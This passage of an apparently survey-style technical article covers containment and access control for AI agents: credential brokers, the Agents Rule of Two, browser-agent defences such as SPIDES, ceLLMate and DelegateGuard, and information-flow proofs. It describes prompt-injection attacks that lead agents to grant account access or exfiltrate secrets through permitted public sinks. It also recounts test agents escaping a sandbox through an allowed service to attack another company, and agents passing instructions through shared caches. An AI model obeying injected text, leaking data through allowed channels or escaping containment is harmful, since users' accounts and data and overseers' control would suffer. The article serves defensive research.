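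Many services also require a password or key. A credential broker keeps the credential out of the agent's reach and adds it to the agent's requests, as the proxy for Claude Code's placeholders does. The host can withdraw access by switching off the broker. Tallam cites a 90-day healthcare deployment of nine agents that combined such brokers with lists of permitted hosts. Automated security testing there found four high-severity problems, so brokers and lists alone don't make a deployment safe.

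As with the placeholders, an injection can still make the agent use whatever the key permits. The broker can reduce this risk by accepting only certain operations and limiting how many times each is used. Other work in Tallam's survey shows that a time limit alone works badly for fast agents. If an agent makes *v* calls per second and its access expires after *T* seconds, it may make up to *v* × *T* calls after the user has withdrawn permission. At ten calls per second, a one-minute limit allows 600 calls, whereas a limit on uses caps the number of calls regardless of the agent's speed. The broker must also be able to read the requests it completes, so a fault in it exposes every service whose key it holds.

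### Permitted services that reach further

A broker that adds its key to any request is a confused deputy, and so is a permitted service that acts on whatever its clients name. Suppose the host permits a translation service that accepts web addresses. If the agent gives it the stranger's address, the service fetches that page with its own network access, and the stranger receives whatever the address contains. The list of permitted hosts still has only one entry, but the graph continues past it:

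```
agent -> translation service -> any server
```

The operator of a permitted host has to know what the service will do for its clients, including what it does because of a bug, to know what the host adds to the agent's authority. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through the only service their sandbox allowed and then attacked another company's systems.

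Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says a virtual machine won't contain a capable agent. He cites a test of the model GPT 5.6-Cyber that led the tester to conclude that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much code that an agent can attack. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), says agents in separate sandboxes can also influence each other by leaving instructions in a service they share, such as a package cache. Email or shared documents would work just as well.

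A stronger virtual machine would address the tester's objection but not Green's, because the instructions travel through a service that the sandbox is supposed to allow. Giving each agent its own store would help with Green's objection, in the same way as separate logs for the invoice assistant and the supplier agent. But narrow references don't help if the agent can break the software that enforces them.

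Anthropic treats containment as one part of a trade-off between the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Its engineers write that safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's access. A year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. They accept it because not using agents also has growing disadvantages, though this argument carries less weight from a company that sells agents. A lower likelihood of failure doesn't automatically offset greater possible damage, and a user who can't tolerate a particular loss still has to limit the agent's access so that it can't cause that loss.

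### Keeping web pages apart from private data

The host can also split the work between two agents. One reads supplier websites and has no access to the invoices. The other has the invoices but no web access, and receives only prices from the first agent, in a fixed numeric format. An attacker who controls the first agent can then report a false price, but can't obtain an invoice or pass on an instruction.

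*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies a general form of this separation, the Agents Rule of Two. Let *U* stand for untrusted input, *S* for sensitive data, and *X* for a channel that sends data out or changes something. A session may have any two of these properties but never all three:

{*U*, *S*, *X*} ⊄ *properties of the session*

The properties remain after the host withdraws the access that caused them. If an agent has read the payroll, closing the payroll folder doesn't remove the salaries from its conversation, so the session keeps *S*. Sub-agents inherit the properties, and an agent can't reset them by requesting a new session.

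This prevents tasks that need private data and web text in the same context, such as checking a supplier's published terms against the firm's confidential contract. The rule also applies however narrow the channel is. The invoice assistant reads text from strangers, sees private figures and sends mail, so the rule, read literally, forbids it even though it can send only one short text to one accountant. The web reader also still needs to know what to look up, and its requests reveal some of the firm's interests to the sites it visits.

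### The logged-in browser

Many agents use a browser instead of separate tools. After a user logs in, the browser normally keeps a cookie, a piece of data that it sends with later requests so the site can identify the user. An agent that works in this browser therefore needs no password. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes how agents built as browser extensions inherit all the user's active sessions. When the agent clicks a button, the site treats the click as the user's, so a logged-in session is a form of ambient authority.

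Browsers separate sites with the same-origin policy, which restricts how a script from one origin (a combination of protocol, server name and port) can interact with another. An agent can move text between sites without violating this policy, because it can read a page on one site and type the text into another, as a person would. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that restoring the policy for agents would be neither sufficient nor necessary. It wouldn't stop an agent from copying private account details into a public comment on the same site, and it would obstruct a user who wants to collect laptop prices from several shops in a note-taking app.

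*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tests what strangers can do with a user's logged-in session. A user asks the agent to summarise a page about billing exports. An attacker has added two sentences to the page that describe an access review as blocking the work and recommend its default positive option. The review is on another site where the user is logged in, and clicking its button gives a third party access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the injected text makes the agent register an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

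Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 carried out the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the injection, the agents sent no unauthorised request in any of 92 runs. Websites defend against forged requests by checking that each request comes from the site's genuine form, but the agent had opened and submitted that form. With an added instruction that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 consent attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded.

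Hossen's remedy moves the check to the service. Before the agent starts, trusted code draws up a fixed list of what the task authorises (a third party and account, or an address), and the service rejects everything else. The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs with this check, and the service rejected every one. All 73 control runs in which the user had named the action succeeded. The rejections only confirm that the check works, because the list excluded those requests. In practice, services would have to accept such lists, and someone would have to derive them correctly from the user's words. A real service might also require a second login or confirmation, which the test service did not.

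### Rules for requests and labels for pages

A host can't write useful rules for individual clicks, because a click at the same position may open a message on one page and delete it on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent forbidden to navigate to a site reached it through a search engine. Their browser extension therefore checks the requests the browser sends to servers. Each site's operator publishes a list that maps requests to actions such as `PlaceOrder`, and the operator or another trusted party writes policies for these actions, such as a maximum price.

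At the start of a task, a language model selects policies using only the user's request and the policies' descriptions, and the user confirms them. If Ana asks the agent to buy a coffee maker for at most 50 dollars, the extension can block a more expensive order. It can also count orders, so the agent can't buy two for 49 dollars each. In tests, models selected policies with over 94 percent accuracy. The extension blocked the attacks in the WASP benchmark and added 7.25 to 15 percent to response times.

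ceLLMate limits which requests the agent can make but doesn't track what influenced them. An injected review can still decide which coffee maker the agent buys. If an operator's list is incomplete, the agent has the same access to the missing actions as it would without ceLLMate.

SPIDES, by contrast, tracks influence. The operators of sites on the user's trusted list mark which parts of a page they vouch for and which sites may receive them. The host then hides untrusted or private text behind placeholders such as `[var_2]`. The agent can have a second model without tools process the hidden text. It can also reveal the text, after which the host treats everything the agent writes as influenced by it. The rules depend on the action:

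- Clicking or submitting on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, requires that no untrusted text has influenced the action.
- Filling in a form without submitting it, or any interaction with an untrusted site, requires either the same or that the destination may receive all the data involved.
- Running the agent's own code in the page is always forbidden.

If an action breaks a rule, the host asks the user. Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output once the model has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, while 53.2 to 73.2 percent succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval only when data crosses between sites. Agents under SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of the ordinary tasks.

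The zero follows from the rules if the labels are right and the user approves only safe requests. The test assumed a user who recognises every unsafe request, but in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, most testers let a dangerous command through. SPIDES also needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, against 0.22 for SOPGuard.

The labels are a larger obstacle. Unmarked text on a trusted site counts as trusted and public, so an injected customer review can trigger a purchase until the shop marks its reviews. Labels also identify recipients only by site, so they can't distinguish the accountant from a stranger on the same mail service. Because the second rule accepts either condition, private data may go to an unauthorised site if no untrusted text was involved. The rule therefore protects against attackers, but not against a model that picks the wrong site.

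### DelegateGuard

Browser agents often pass subtasks to other agents, and the rules then have to follow the delegation. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, combine references, labels and sinks in a monitor outside the model. Each agent works under a grant with seven parts:

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

Here *h* is the agent that holds the grant, *p* the purpose, *L* the permitted data labels, *O* the operations, *S* the sinks, *d* the remaining depth of delegation, and *r* records whether someone has revoked the grant. The monitor allows an action only if all of these conditions hold:

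- The agent that requests it is *h*, and its purpose falls within *p*.
- The operation is in *O* and the sink is in *S*.
- Every label on the data it moves is in *L*.
- Nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it came from.

A sub-agent's grant can't include anything its parent's grant lacks, and its *d* must be smaller than the parent's. When the user cancels a task, the monitor revokes the whole chain of grants, so a worker that resumes afterward can't continue.

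In the main example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and has a worker format the result. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. The worker's grant allows only one sink, the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer. A trusted component called the adapter creates the first grant from the user's task, and the programs that fetch the data attach the labels. The host must also prevent workers from opening their own network connections, because the monitor controls only actions that pass through it.

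Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks on five office workflows. One small open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and another did so in 44. The monitor blocked every proposal, as any correct implementation would, because the attacks broke explicit rules. A more useful result is that 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded when the adapter added one external sink to the grants for convenience, even though the monitor hadn't changed. Each check takes only one or two microseconds, so speed is not a reason to leave it out.

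They then designed 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted authority. Some passed secrets through shared memory or declared secret data unlabelled, and others used a permitted sink that outsiders can read.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Rules for which labels may reach which sinks | 3 | 0 |
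| Search of outgoing data for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better here than a plain list of sinks. But it blocked all ten of the other attempts, in which an agent continued a cancelled task or sent the wrong data to a permitted sink, while the list allowed them all. The search for secrets would work less well in real use, because in the test it looked for a known marker that the researchers had planted.

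All three of DelegateGuard's leaks occurred in the code-review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a comment that anyone can read. The same weakness appeared when agents held longer conversations and could revise a plan after a refusal. In those tests, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked without the monitor and nine leaked with it, all in code review. A further 84 attacks targeted three other workflows with publicly visible sinks, and 36 succeeded.

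### Why the public comment leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this isn't a fault of their implementation. Take any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but ignores the content and amount of the data. If a sink is both authorised and observable by an outsider, some run that the monitor allows delivers any chosen secret through it. The proof has four steps:

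1. The sink is authorised, so the monitor allows some harmless message to it.
2. Replace the message's text with the secret and leave everything else the same.
3. The monitor decides only from what stayed the same, so it allows this message too.
4. The outsider reads the secret at the sink.

The result applies to any fixed list of permitted hosts. It also shows two ways around the problem. One is for a monitor to limit how much text can be sent, as the invoice assistant's mail object does by allowing one text of 200 characters. This limits the size of a leak but doesn't prevent one, since a permitted search term of 20 characters can still carry 120 bits.

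The argument can also fail at step 2, which assumes that the labels stay the same when the secret replaces the harmless text. In the 26 attacks, the untrusted agent declared its own labels, although the design leaves this to the programs that fetch the data. If labels reliably followed the data, text from the payroll would carry the payroll's label, and the monitor could refuse it. Reliable labels still wouldn't help where the policy lets data with the secret's label reach the public sink. The code-review workflow allows this because its comments have to discuss an undisclosed vulnerability.

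### What information-flow control can prove

Information-flow control provides such labels. ChainCaps' value budgets are one form of it, and TACIT's `Classified` wrapper enforces a similar rule through types. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label, such as secret or untrusted. A result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it, including the conditions that decided whether a piece of code ran.

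Conditions are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking misses a leak of this kind, written out here in simple form:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp = False
if tmp:                  rich = False
if rich:                 send_email("rich!")
```

Suppose the balance is above the threshold. The program sets `tmp` to false, and `tmp` becomes secret because the balance decided its value. The next line does nothing, so `rich` keeps its original value and its public label. The program sends the email, and its recipient learns about the balance. A system that adds labels only when an assignment runs can't label a variable that the program didn't assign. The LLMbda calculus has a similar risk in the conversation with the model, so it stops a run in which a secret would decide whether a public conversation changes.

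The main theorem is a form of noninterference. Imagine an observer who sees only data up to a certain label, and two starting situations that differ only in data this observer can't see, such as the payroll. Because a model's answers are random, each situation produces a distribution of visible results, *μ*₀ and *μ*₁. If every run finishes, the theorem gives *μ*₀ = *μ*₁, so the observer learns nothing about the payroll. Some runs never finish or stop at a failed check, so the general statement is weaker. There is a distribution *ω*, with a total probability of at most 1, such that

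*μ*₀ ≤ *ω* and *μ*₁ ≤ *ω*

The statistical distance between *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ is therefore at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish. If 2 percent of runs fail to finish in each situation, the distance is at most 0.02.

For `fetch`, this means that if the tool accepts only public addresses, the 120 bits in an address can carry any information except information about the payroll. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code the model writes during the task, and Lean has checked the proof.

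A program can also endorse an untrusted value, which means declaring it trusted. A second theorem guarantees that secrets stay protected no matter how the program uses endorsement or what untrusted text an attacker supplies.

Both theorems assume that the developer labels every source correctly and puts a check in front of every sink. They also assume that all data sources are part of the program, but a real website is outside it and may change between requests. The execution model has no clock, so the time between two requests can still leak information.

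### What the labels cost

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in their language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, along with CaMeL. The table shows how many of 48 runs (16 tasks, three times each) completed the task without an attack:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, checks on | 36 | 31 |
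| Randori, checks on, no endorsement | not tested | 26 |

With only sixteen tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, so the difference between Randori and CaMeL without checks could easily be due to chance. CaMeL loses nearly half its completed tasks with both models, so that result is less likely to be chance. Strict labels make many of these tasks impossible, as with PACE's path check.

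Randori avoids much of this loss by letting the model endorse certain data when it writes its plan, before it has read anything from outside. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. But in about two thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed an operation that the plan would never contain, so planning before reading is enough to stop it without labels.

Both successful attacks used the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack but also blocks the legitimate payment.
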